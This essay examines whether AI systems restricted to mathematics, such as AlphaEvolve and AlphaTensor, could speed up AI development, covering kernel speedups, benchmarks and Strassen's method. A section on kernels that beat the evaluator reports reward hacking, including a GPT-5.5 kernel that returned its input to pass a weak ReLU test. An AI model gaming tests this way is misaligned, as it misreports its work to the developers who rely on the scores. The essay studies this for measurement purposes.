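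Excluding a subject from a system's knowledge is difficult because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build a really good mathematician that never knew whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111 and ignore the rule that a number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9. He suspects that a simple attempt at exclusion would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of the forbidden subject but does the same job. AI development is connected to linear algebra, probability and optimization, and a system without those would be a poor mathematician.

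Yudkowsky suggests a way around this, because most practical purposes need only a good-enough exclusion, not total ignorance of one subject combined with the best possible accuracy about everything else. A later forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, is more pessimistic about very capable systems. Exclusion is much easier for a system as small as AlphaTensor, because its training never included any knowledge of AI.

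Another Arbital article, *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, describes restricting how a system may change rather than what it knows. Developers build the system from algorithms that people understand and get its power from, for example, a very large computing cluster. The system does not modify itself much, and in the article's main example people continuously monitor it. The hope is that this would simplify many safety problems, such as limiting dangerous abilities and preserving a system's goals when it modifies itself.

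A ban on self-modification comes closer to keeping a system out of AI development, because an AI that improves itself is a feedback loop without people in it. But the ban covers only what the system does to itself, not what its developers do with its results. AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite itself, yet its developers used it to speed up the training of Gemini, the model it relies on. The ban may also be hard to enforce. People can't change how their brains do arithmetic, so they built calculators, and a system that can't modify itself might similarly build tools to get around its limits.

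None of these authors claims that ignorance keeps a system out of AI development, and Hubinger comes close to denying it. The argument therefore has to be reconstructed from their reasoning:

1. Improving AI requires knowledge of how neural networks learn, of the hardware and software that run them, and of which steps are slow.
2. A system trained only on abstract mathematics doesn't have this knowledge.
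3. It can't pick up enough of it from its problems or evaluators.
4. People will rarely supply the missing knowledge, either when they choose the problems or when they use the results. (This is the premise most open to doubt.)
5. Therefore, the system will rarely contribute to AI development.

Premise 4 is doubtful because a system has to understand people to deceive them, but it can contribute to AI development without any concept of AI, as long as someone else recognizes that its mathematical results are useful. Without premise 4, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the system won't set out to improve AI on its own initiative. That conclusion is much more reassuring to someone who worries mainly about what an AI might do by itself than to someone who worries about how fast its developers are moving.

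### The argument from small gains

Several writers were unimpressed by AlphaEvolve's results, or impressed by only some of them. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, calls the numbers "ok" but "so far not good enough" to matter for a high-level analysis. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a better way of dividing matrices into tiles, so it isn't evidence that new mathematics sped up training. The newsletter wrongly attributes the cut to a better matrix multiplication algorithm.

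In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the new matrix multiplication schemes have much practical or theoretical value, though he stresses that he is not an expert on these problems. The 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. He calculates that for ordinary matrices the true count is between 50 and 144, compared with 49 for Strassen's method. This objection lost most of its force within weeks, when a version appeared that uses rational coefficients instead of complex ones. His other objection still stands. Theorists already know methods whose operation count grows as about N^2.37, well below the new scheme's N^2.79, although those methods are completely impractical.

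Davis also reports that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the company could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. But he finds AlphaEvolve's savings in Google's data centers and in Gemini's training impressive, as far as he can judge from the published details. He therefore supports the argument for the mathematical results but not for the engineering ones.

In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, researcher Simon Frieder expects AlphaEvolve to work only on the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can present as problems to be solved through code. That slice includes much of the engineering behind AI training, such as kernels and schedulers, so a narrow tool can still be broadly useful to AI developers. In the same article, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, advises skepticism about the reported results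 until a wider community has tested such systems.

*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, gives a reason why gains of this kind might stay small even in total. It responds to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI makes AI research many times faster within a few years, and doesn't discuss AlphaEvolve. The essay describes getting more FLOPs out of the chips as an area of "marginal gains". In its view, such work makes a model a bit better, but the ideas that led to GPT-3 and to reasoning models such as o1 came from examining data, building intuition and betting on large runs. The essay also argues that a feedback loop is unlikely to sustain itself because progress depends so heavily on additional compute.

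One reader, who thinks a rapid acceleration is likely, replied that the forecast relies on AI systems outperforming people at AI research as a whole, including the messy parts, and not on compute efficiency. For restricted systems, this reply strengthens the argument from small gains, because both sides expect any large acceleration to come from general research ability, which a system that works only on mathematics wouldn't have.

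Other work estimates how much a shortage of compute would slow a software feedback loop. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, one estimate of the returns to research falls by about a factor of three, to below 1, when it includes limits on compute. At returns below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the result. The essay proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind such estimates.

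No one in this group makes the whole argument, so this one also has to be reconstructed:

1. Each gain is small, such as the 1% saved on training Gemini.
2. Each gain has a ceiling. Amdahl's law limits what a faster kernel can save, and no software can push a chip past its peak speed.
3. Each gain happens once. After engineers install a better kernel, little remains to be saved there, and the system doesn't go on finding similar savings elsewhere. (This is the premise most open to doubt.)
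4. Other sources of progress are so much larger that developers would reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time anyway.
5. Therefore, the contribution is too small to matter.

A rough calculation supports premise 4. If better algorithms double the effective compute for language models about every eight months, as the 2024 estimate suggests, then a 1% saving equals about 0.0145 of a doubling, or three and a half days of progress at that rate. Some of the gains might also have arrived without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that later design tools independently found the simplification AlphaEvolve made to a TPU circuit.

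Premise 2 is true but still allows large speedups. At the 20% utilization that NVIDIA's engineers found, training jobs could in principle run up to five times as fast before reaching peak speed. Peak speed also doesn't limit the gains from algorithms that need fewer operations.

Premise 3 fits AlphaTensor much better than AlphaEvolve. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a core component of its infrastructure and using it regularly to design TPUs. If a system keeps finding savings in new places, their combined effect matters more than the size of any one. Seventy successive gains of 1% would double the work done by the same hardware.

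The argument from small gains is stronger for a system that works only on mathematics than for AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's reported savings came from engineering problems that such a system might never receive. But the line between mathematical and engineering problems is not very clear. Novikov and colleagues posed Google's scheduling problem as a two-dimensional form of bin packing, a standard mathematical problem that FunSearch had already worked on.

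## The case that it cannot, and the case that the choice of problems decides

Google could have given its scheduling problem to a system restricted to mathematics. One opposing view, which generalizes from this example, is that training a model consists of linear algebra, packing and code optimization, so a strong enough solver of such problems will speed up AI regardless of what it knows about AI. Another view is that a system's limits matter less than who chooses its problems and uses its answers.

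### Training as a set of mathematical problems

Most of AlphaEvolve's engineering problems make sense without any mention of AI. Novikov and colleagues describe four of them, and each has a fairly abstract core:

| Part of the computing stack | The abstract problem | What the evaluator measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster scheduler | Pack items with two sizes (processor and memory needs) into bins as they arrive | Performance in a simulator built from past workloads |
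| Matrix multiplication kernel | Choose the three dimensions of a tile for any matrix sizes | Running time on real TPUs |
| Circuit inside a TPU | Find a smaller circuit that computes the same function | Area and power use |
| Compiler output for attention | Find a faster program that gives the same output | Running time, with outputs checked on random inputs |

The attention code was for running a finished model, and the other three problems bear on training.

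The answers can be just as abstract. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each available machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the same share for memory. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c = m, so they favor machines where the job would use up processor and memory at the same rate. A job that takes half of each scores −3. A job that takes 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory scores −5.25, and it would leave the machine with memory that few other jobs could use. Nothing in the formula refers to AI.

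AlphaEvolve did have help, since it started from Google's existing rule and was scored by a simulator containing Google's data. But a system that knew less would have had the same help. The kernel is a clearer example. According to Novikov and colleagues, someone who sets tile sizes by hand has to understand the matrix unit's best shapes, its memory capacity, the needs of neighboring operations and the details of the compiler. Running time combines the effects of all of these into one number, which a search can lower without understanding any of them. AlphaEvolve isn't a clean test of this, because Gemini probably knows a lot about chips. AlphaTensor is a better one, since it tailored schemes to a chip from running times alone. This is the best reason to think a system might learn enough from its evaluators to help AI developers.

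*Article Review*, a forum post written a week after AlphaTensor was announced, argues that in principle an AI that finds faster matrix multiplication could make AI training more effective, and the smarter AI could then make more discoveries, until it became arbitrarily powerful. In practice, the post expects AlphaTensor's algorithms to go unused because of their numerical stability (how well they keep rounding errors under control). It also doubts that speeding up one step by 10–20% would make an AI much smarter.

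That reply holds for AlphaTensor but not for a much stronger solver. However, a solver of unlimited strength could speed up almost anything with a measurable score, so the argument is interesting only if it applies to systems that people might soon build.

Other writers count narrow tools as part of AI improving itself, without arguing the point at length. Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023), a list from the Center for AI Safety, includes AI systems that design GPU circuits. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covers AscendGYM, a benchmark for using AI to write kernels for Huawei's chips, in his newsletter *Import AI 482*. He expects it to help China with "its own form of RSI", or recursive self-improvement. Neither is writing about a system restricted to mathematics, but a kernel benchmark is close to a ready-made evaluator, and a fairly narrow system could work on it.

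### Drexler's account of AI research

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gives a much fuller account of how narrow systems could advance AI. He expects progress to come through services, which are systems that each perform a task for a client, and he expects some services to develop others. He argues against the common picture of a single AI agent that rewrites itself until it far surpasses people.

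Drexler argues that if advances in AI let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, people can also automate and speed up the parts of AI research they still do, since those are human tasks too. The research divides into loosely connected jobs such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. He points to work from 2017 in which programs searched for better training settings, rules for updating a network's parameters and network designs.

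Each improved tool helps developers build the next one, so AI progress per unit of human effort could rise "without obvious bound" even though no system modifies itself. A ban on self-modification would not affect this process.

Drexler recommends narrow systems because he thinks developers can test and control them more easily than a general agent that modifies itself. Yet he expects them to lead to AI development at a pace with no obvious limits, and he acknowledges that they would make such general agents easier to build. His account therefore gives little support to building narrow systems as a way to slow AI down.

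In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler gives an older example. Practitioners once worked out the gradients for each family of models by hand, which was laborious and error-prone. The software library Theano and its successors automated the calculus. Drexler thinks that this, together with large datasets and GPUs, set off the deep learning revolution. Calculus is mathematics, and a program can apply its rules without any information about what a neural network is for. But machine-learning researchers built Theano for their own work, so the example also suggests that people's choice of problems matters.

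The same essay gives a reason to think Amdahl's law understates the value of a faster kernel. Drexler cites FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, as an example of an optimization that can make new architectures practical at large scale. If tools that write kernels make such optimizations easier, they affect which models are practical to train, as well as how long a given model takes to train.

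Drexler's argument doesn't show that mathematical systems alone would get very far, because its premise covers every human task. He writes that removing one bottleneck yields only incremental change, and that removing all of them would mean a revolution. In 2019 he expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. In his later essay, general-purpose language models have an important role in proposing solutions, judging results and using the specialized tools. Systems restricted to mathematics would leave most of that work to people or to more general AI. Drexler's account gives good reason to expect a mathematical solver to contribute something, but little idea of how much.

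### The person who sets the problem

In a diagram in the AlphaEvolve white paper, the human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". Novikov and colleagues present this division of labor as a description of how the tool works, not as a safety measure. The safety version of the problem-chooser view is a reconstruction, although some of Drexler's ideas come close to it.

The argument is roughly that a discovery system does nothing until someone gives it an evaluator, and its answer changes nothing until someone uses it. Both steps happen outside the system, where other people can check them. An auditor can read an evaluator, and a company can record each decision to change a production kernel. It is much harder to find out what a neural network has learned, or to remove part of it. On this view, a safety rule should cover which problems people may pose and what they may do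 with the answers, but need not limit what the system learns.

This applies to AlphaTensor as well as AlphaEvolve. *Article Review* compares Google's claim that AlphaTensor's algorithms are provably correct to a claim that a chess program provably follows the rules of chess. In both cases, people built the guarantee into the rules of the game. One reader replied that building a guarantee into a problem might be a promising approach to safety, though extending it to general agents still looked impossible. But AlphaTensor's guarantee covers only correctness, and a correct algorithm can still speed up AI development.

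Drexler also thinks developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate. He expects people to move toward describing tasks and evaluating performance as AI takes over the technical work.

Drexler separates three ways in which people can be involved in AI research. Participation means doing part of the work, which can cause delays. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching for signs of danger, such as unexpected capabilities, so that people can step in. He argues that oversight doesn't have to slow AI research down, because guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main research cycle. He also thinks basic research requires very little human intervention, since its results don't have to affect the world directly. That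 won't reassure someone who is worried about the pace of basic AI research. His account supports the idea that people can direct narrow systems, but it doesn't support the idea that they would direct them away from AI.

The view also does not account well for published results. A mathematician might choose a packing problem out of curiosity, and an engineer at another company might use the answer in a data center. The mathematician would have no say in how others used the result. Controlling that would probably require keeping some mathematics secret, which most mathematicians would dislike.

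Pure mathematics could also help AI without anyone applying the results. Novikov and colleagues suggest distilling AlphaEvolve's performance into the next generation of its base models, that is, training those models to do directly what now takes a long search. They think this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. If it works, a developer could train a better language model even on the records of searches for sphere packings. A rule about problems and their uses would also have to cover those records.

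### Where the four views part

The arguments from ignorance and from small gains are reassuring about restricted systems. The view that training is mathematics isn't, and the problem-chooser view is reassuring only under some conditions. The disagreement comes down to seven questions:

- How large are the gains? Small, isolated savings favor the argument from small gains, and large ones favor the view that training is mathematics. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate". The answer partly depends on whether the count includes engineering time saved and new architectures made affordable, in addition to shorter training runs.
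- Do mathematical records carry over to training? If schemes with fewer multiplications also run faster on real chips, a system that works only on pure mathematics can contribute directly, which is bad for both reassuring arguments. If only the engineering problems produce savings, the argument from ignorance looks better for a system like AlphaTensor. The problem-chooser view looks better for a system like AlphaEvolve, which can work on either kind of problem.
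- What does older automatic tuning show? Autotuning is automatic search over versions of a program for the one that runs fastest on a given machine. Superoptimization is the search for the best program equivalent to a given one, an idea from the 1980s. The early programs of both kinds had no knowledge of AI. If such programs made AI's basic routines much faster, ignorance is poor protection. If their gains mostly came once and then stopped, that supports the argument from small gains.
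- Does running data centers count? A better scheduler makes room for more training, but also for everything else a company runs. If this counts as contributing to AI progress, a system can contribute without any connection to AI, which favors the view that training is mathematics. If only improvements to training itself count, the reassuring arguments are on firmer ground. This is partly a matter of definition, so it would help to know how much of the freed capacity goes to AI.
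- Can people recognize AI-relevant problems? If reviewers can, the problem-chooser view offers a workable rule. If a packing problem from a warehouse looks the same as one from a data center, it doesn't. Poor recognition would also help the argument from ignorance, because a result that no one connects to AI goes unused. But engineers looking for savings have a stronger reason to find the connection than reviewers do.
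- Do the gains compound? Novikov and colleagues say that the feedback loop for improving AlphaEvolve takes months. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research, which is a much broader condition than solving mathematical problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none of them can yet build its successor alone. If a mathematical system's gains compound on their own, the argument from small gains fails. If they compound only as part of a wider process that depends on general AI, Drexler may be right about the process even though the mathematical system adds little to it.
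- Who holds the choice? The problem-chooser view is most reassuring if the people choosing have no stake in faster AI. Google DeepMind set AlphaEvolve's engineering problems, and it also develops Gemini. In that situation the view may correctly explain why AlphaEvolve helped AI development, but it gives no reason to expect anything different next time. If AI systems start choosing their own problems, there is no longer a person making the choice, and the outcome depends on what the solver can do.

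## How large the measured speedups are

Published speedups in AI code range from 1% on a whole training run to about 1,000 times on a single benchmark problem. Much of that range comes from differences in what the new code replaced and how much of the job the measurement covered, so these figures alone are a poor guide to how much discovery systems contribute to AI development.

### What Google and its customers report

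Google has published several AlphaEvolve results for its own AI code and chips, and two for customers' models. (The scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of its fleet's capacity is a separate case, since it serves every kind of job.)

| Result | Reported gain | Compared with | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | 23% faster, 1% less training time | A rule by Google's experts | Google timed it on matrix shapes kept out of the search |
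| Attention code, for running a finished model | 32% faster | Optimized compiler output | Google's experts confirmed that it is correct |
| Steps before and after attention | 15% faster | Optimized compiler output | Same as above |
| Circuit inside a TPU | No figure | An already optimized design | TPU designers confirmed that it is correct |
| Klarna's transformer model | Training speed doubled | Not stated | Not stated |
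| Schrödinger's models of atomic forces | About 4× in training and use | Not stated | Not stated |

The Gemini kernel had the most careful test. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users request, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and tested the winning rule for tile sizes on the other half. The rule sped up the kernel by 23% compared with one written by Google's own experts, which is a respectable gain. A tougher comparison would have been a separate search for the best tile sizes for each matrix shape. Kernel engineers also use that method, but it interrupts research because they have to repeat the search whenever a shape changes.

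The source of the 1% figure is less clear. Novikov and colleagues call it a "corresponding" reduction in training time, without saying whether they timed full training runs or calculated it from the kernel's share of training time. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeat both figures in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, which announces the system's release to businesses, but that isn't a second measurement.

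AlphaEvolve made attention 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster by editing the compiler's output for one configuration of a heavily used model that runs on GPUs. The combined speedup must be between those figures, but the overall saving is unknown because the white paper doesn't give these steps' share of the model's total running time. The paper describes the tiling rule as running in production, but for the attention code it mentions only a possible use in compilers.

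AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU, but gave no figure for the gain. Later design tools also found the improvement, so AlphaEvolve may have added nothing to the finished chip, and the main benefit was finding the change earlier. In 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, praised a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that AlphaEvolve had proposed for the next generation of TPUs, but he also gave no figure.

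The gains reported for AlphaEvolve's customers are much larger and much harder to assess. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Klarna, a payments company, had doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving its quality, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, had gotten a speedup of about four times on models that predict the forces between atoms. The announcement doesn't include the original code, the hardware or how either company timed the work. A technical lead at Schrödinger says the faster models are valuable to the business but gives no measurements. Google also sells AlphaEvolve to businesses, so it had a reason to pick its best cases.

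Klarna's improvement in quality suggests that AlphaEvolve changed more than kernels. A faster kernel normally leaves a model's results as they were.

### What a 1% saving is worth

Amdahl's law normally predicts the overall gain from the speedup of one part. It also works backwards. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the job saves

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means that the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time and saves the other 18.7%. If that saving is 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel originally took 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of training time. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its original share was about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%, and AlphaEvolve has already saved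 about a fifth of that.

The estimate is rough because Google rounded its figure. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the kernel's share between about 3% and 8%.

Even 8% is far below the 60% or so of forward and backward time that matrix multiplication took in the Llama 3 measurement by Kurzynski and colleagues, probably because Gemini's training uses many kernels and Google reported on only one. If AlphaEvolve had sped up 60% of the work by the same 23%, it would have saved about 11% of the time.

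A saving can also be converted into days of progress. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by g each year, a speedup of S is worth

days = 365 × ln S / ln g

A 1% saving gives S = 1/0.99. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, close to the 2024 estimate for language models, the saving is worth 365 × 0.01005/1.0986, or about 3.3 days of algorithmic progress. At 6× a year, it is worth about two days. It is worth even less compared with the growth in effective compute, which also includes bigger training runs. Pilz and colleagues note that the computation in the largest runs has doubled about every six months. Together with 3× a year from better algorithms, that makes about 12× a year, so a 1% saving is worth about a day and a half of growth.

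Only Google gets these time savings, because other laboratories don't have the kernel. AlphaEvolve also cut the engineering work from months to days, but getting the kernel sooner saved little training time. If Google got it three months early, it saved an extra 1% of three months' training, which is less than one day. The engineers' freed time is probably more valuable, but neither formula includes it.

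### Why a customer can double its speed

The formula only makes sense for code that was already close to the best available, as Gemini's probably was. Klarna doubled its training speed, which the formula converts to about 230 days of progress at 3× a year, but that doesn't put Klarna 230 days ahead of the leading laboratories.

Customers start from whatever code they have, and according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, it only has to solve the problem, "even if sub-optimally". Many companies write their models in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and ordinary PyTorch code runs far slower than the chip allows. NVIDIA's *SOLAR* (2026) calculates the shortest time in which a chip could do a given piece of work. On average, PyTorch took 4.3 times as long as this limit for single operations, 21.6 times as long for short chains of operations, and 54.6 times as long for whole networks. Real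 code won't reach the limit, but a factor of two is small compared with such a gap.

One line of code closes some of the gap by turning on TF32, a lower-precision number format that NVIDIA's data-center chips have offered since 2020. TF32 lets the chip's matrix units handle ordinary 32-bit matrix products. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and Stanford, reports that this speeds up large matrix products by up to eight times, with a negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks. A company that had never turned TF32 on could double its speed by doing so, without any new discovery. It could also double its speed by raising utilization from the 20% that NVIDIA's engineers found typical to the roughly 40% that Meta reached with Llama 3.1.

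The other difference is how much of the job changed. By Amdahl's law, doubling a job's speed requires changing parts that take up at least half of its time, and quadrupling it requires changing parts that take up at least three-quarters. Neither customer's gain can have come from speeding up a single kernel that takes 5% of the job's time.

Poor starting code is probably only part of the explanation, since AlphaEvolve also sped up Google's optimized attention code by 32%. But because of it, the largest reported gains are the least informative about the frontier of AI. They mostly help companies catch up, which is closer to what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect (the same performance for less money) than to a better frontier model.

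### Kernel-writing agents

Other companies have built systems much like AlphaEvolve that write kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system, which writes kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. It uses language models to write kernels for NVIDIA's chips, AMD's chips and Meta's own, and refines them using measured running times. Meta reports speedups of 1.2 to 17 times over PyTorch on production workloads and a cut in development time from weeks to hours, all based on its own measurements.

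Meta compared one of its new kernels with two baselines. The kernel performs a one-dimensional convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence. PyTorch has a routine for this, but engineers often reshape the data and call the two-dimensional routine instead, because NVIDIA has optimized it heavily. On a batch of 2,048 sequences, the new kernel ran 2.30 times as fast as the one-dimensional routine but only 1.62 times as fast as the two-dimensional one. On a much wider input, it was slower than both and took about twice as long as the two-dimensional routine. The 17-fold speedup might also be smaller against a stronger baseline.

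Some of Meta's most valuable kernels had no earlier version to compare against, so their benefit is not measured as a speedup. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 kinds of data-preparation steps, and if its own chip lacks a kernel for one of them, separate processors have to do that step. In one deployment, this raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Writing the missing kernel lets the whole model run on Meta's chip.

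Benchmarks make comparison easier because every system gets the same tasks. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write faster kernels for 250 pieces of PyTorch code, from single operations to whole networks. The models' kernels beat PyTorch in fewer than 20% of the tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, re-evaluated the benchmark in its 2025 study of automated kernel engineering. Its quality filters removed 43 tasks, about one in six, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.

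By 2026 the measured speedups were much higher under the standard rules, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writing kernels that averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. These averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out. When Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 for PyTorch as well and tested every kernel on more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, which was still the best of the seven models they tested.

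Although the average speedup is below 1, GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the chains and 32% of the whole networks. An engineer who timed each kernel and kept only the faster ones would still get a speedup. The models wrote their kernels without seeing any timings, so the study doesn't measure what a long search could achieve.

Measuring against the chip's limit avoids the problem of weak baselines. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, give each kernel the score

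score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

where K is the kernel's running time, B is the baseline's and L is the limit. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1, a kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds scores 9/10.5, or 0.86. NVIDIA's own agents had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between baseline and limit.

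The best-checked large speedup comes from this benchmark. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran over a thousand agents at once, all based on Claude Opus 5.5. On 209 problems, its kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of an optimized PyTorch baseline, and NVIDIA's site checked and timed every kernel on its own hardware. One kernel was 1,062 times as fast as the baseline, and two were slower.

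Only a fifth of the benchmark's problems are backward passes, so its results apply more to running models than to training them. Amazon's kernels also fell furthest short of the limit on plain matrix multiplication and full layers, which are a large part of training. Qu and colleagues expect smaller gains when they put the kernels into a system that serves models to users, because such systems already use tuned kernels.

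Across these studies, changing only the baseline can halve the reported speedup:

| Kernels | Against the weaker baseline | Against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *KernelEvolve*, convolution on 2,048 sequences | 2.30× (one-dimensional routine) | 1.62× (two-dimensional routine) |
| GPT-5.5 on chains of operations, in Zhang and colleagues | 1.67× (PyTorch without TF32) | 0.88× (PyTorch with TF32) |
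| Qu and colleagues, timed on Amazon's machines | 11.2× (PyTorch's standard compiler) | 5.3× (the benchmark's baseline) |

Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's test machine, which is the main reason that the last figure exceeds 4.40.

Some studies compare search methods with each other instead of with existing kernels. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports kernels that were on average 2.10 times as good as those found by OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve. On one difficult kernel the ratio was 14.3, which mainly shows how badly OpenEvolve did on that problem. On a separate public task, K-Search beat the best human-written solution.

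K-Search matters more as some evidence that a system with restricted knowledge, working from running times alone, would do worse. OpenEvolve uses its language model mostly to write variations on earlier programs. K-Search also has the model plan, by listing possible optimizations, ranking them and revising the ranking as timings come in. Cao and colleagues credit the improvement to the model's existing knowledge of how to optimize programs, although they didn't test a model without that knowledge.

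Qu and colleagues' agents start "from zero" in the sense that they never see a finished kernel for the problem, but the model had learned from public code, and the agents could read technical documentation and the web. Requiring them to consult extra reference material made no measurable difference to the results. It's more likely that the model already knew most of what it needed than that knowledge of chips doesn't matter.

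### Kernels that beat the evaluator

A strong search tends to exploit gaps in its evaluator. One KernelBench task is to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The benchmark's standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that simply returned its input whenever the input had the same shape as the test data. The kernel passed with a recorded speedup of 374 times.

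This is reward hacking, scoring well without doing the intended work. To catch it, Zhang and colleagues reran every kernel on the test data multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the ReLU trick. The new tests affected 11.6% of the problems. On single operations, they lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On chains of operations, the change of baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop. Overall, the slow baseline distorted the results more than the cheating did.

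Timings can also mislead when a test is too short. KernelBench's original ReLU test took PyTorch only 0.013 milliseconds, but limits such as memory bandwidth show up only under sustained work. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore made the tasks larger, and the ReLU test now takes about 530 times as long.

Later benchmarks have better defenses, but the problem hasn't gone away. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own agents' submissions for reward hacking and removed some problems that agents could exploit. Qu and colleagues found several faults during their run:

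- On one problem, kernels timed several versions of themselves during the test and then used the fastest. The team decided that this was a hack and banned it. Replacing it with a fixed choice cost 6% of the speed.
- Another kernel passed every official test but produced numbers too large for its 16-bit format when the team tried extreme inputs. The team dropped it, and the best speedup on that problem fell from 1.62 times the baseline to about 0.48.
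- For a while, the team's own scoring program accepted kernels that had completed only part of the test. Correcting this lowered some of the best results.

Amazon's kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, so the agents write them faster than people can check them. Qu and colleagues also found no formal method that could prove the kernels correct on these chips, so testing is the only evidence that they are correct.

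Google's results are less exposed to this kind of fault. In the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve could change only how the software divides the matrices, so it could not skip the multiplication. The attention code carried more risk, but human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Klarna and Schrödinger would have written or chosen their own evaluators, and their results depend more on the quality of those tests than on the search. A program that doubled training speed by skipping part of the work would look like a real improvement until someone compared the trained models.

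## Why faster matrix multiplication schemes rarely reach training runs

Most of the kernel gains described so far come from doing the same multiplications more efficiently. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve also found schemes that need fewer multiplications, but no developer is publicly known to have used any fast matrix multiplication scheme in a large training run. A laboratory could be using one without saying so, but AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini came from a better way of cutting matrices into tiles, not from fewer multiplications.

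Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the schoolbook method, 49 with Strassen's method, and 48 with AlphaEvolve's scheme. Strassen's method has been available since 1969, so a lack of better mathematics isn't the main reason that training runs rarely use faster schemes. The reasons developers don't use Strassen's method also apply to the newer schemes.

### Strassen's method on paper

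Split two n × n matrices into four blocks each, of width m = n/2. Multiplying two blocks with the schoolbook method takes m³ multiplications and m³ − m² additions, and adding two blocks takes m² additions. The totals are:

- schoolbook: 8 × (2m³ − m²) + 4m²
- one Strassen step: 7 × (2m³ − m²) + 18m²

One Strassen step uses one fewer m × m block product than standard multiplication, which saves 2m³ − m² operations, but it needs 14m² more operations for additions. The two methods use the same number of operations when 2m − 1 = 14, so m is 7.5 and the break-even width n = 2m is 15.

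In practice n has to be even, so Strassen's method first saves operations at a width of 16, where it saves only 64 of 7,936. The saving grows quickly with width and reaches 12.3% at 1,024, close to the 12.5% that comes from doing seven block products instead of eight. A variant by Shmuel Winograd needs 15 block additions instead of 18, which lowers the break-even width to 12.

### Why the break-even is much larger on a chip

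*Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025) cites eight earlier attempts to run Strassen's method on ordinary processors and GPUs. The method began to improve performance at matrix widths between 896 and 20,000, depending on the study. The paper attributes these thresholds to the extra work of reading, computing and storing intermediate matrices, which an operation count mostly leaves out.

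The break-even size rises from 15 to thousands partly because chips do a multiplication and an addition in one step, so the schoolbook method's additions take no extra steps. If each of Strassen's 18 additions of m × m blocks takes m² steps of its own, the method saves m³ steps but adds 18m². By this rough calculation, it breaks even at m = 18, or n = 36.

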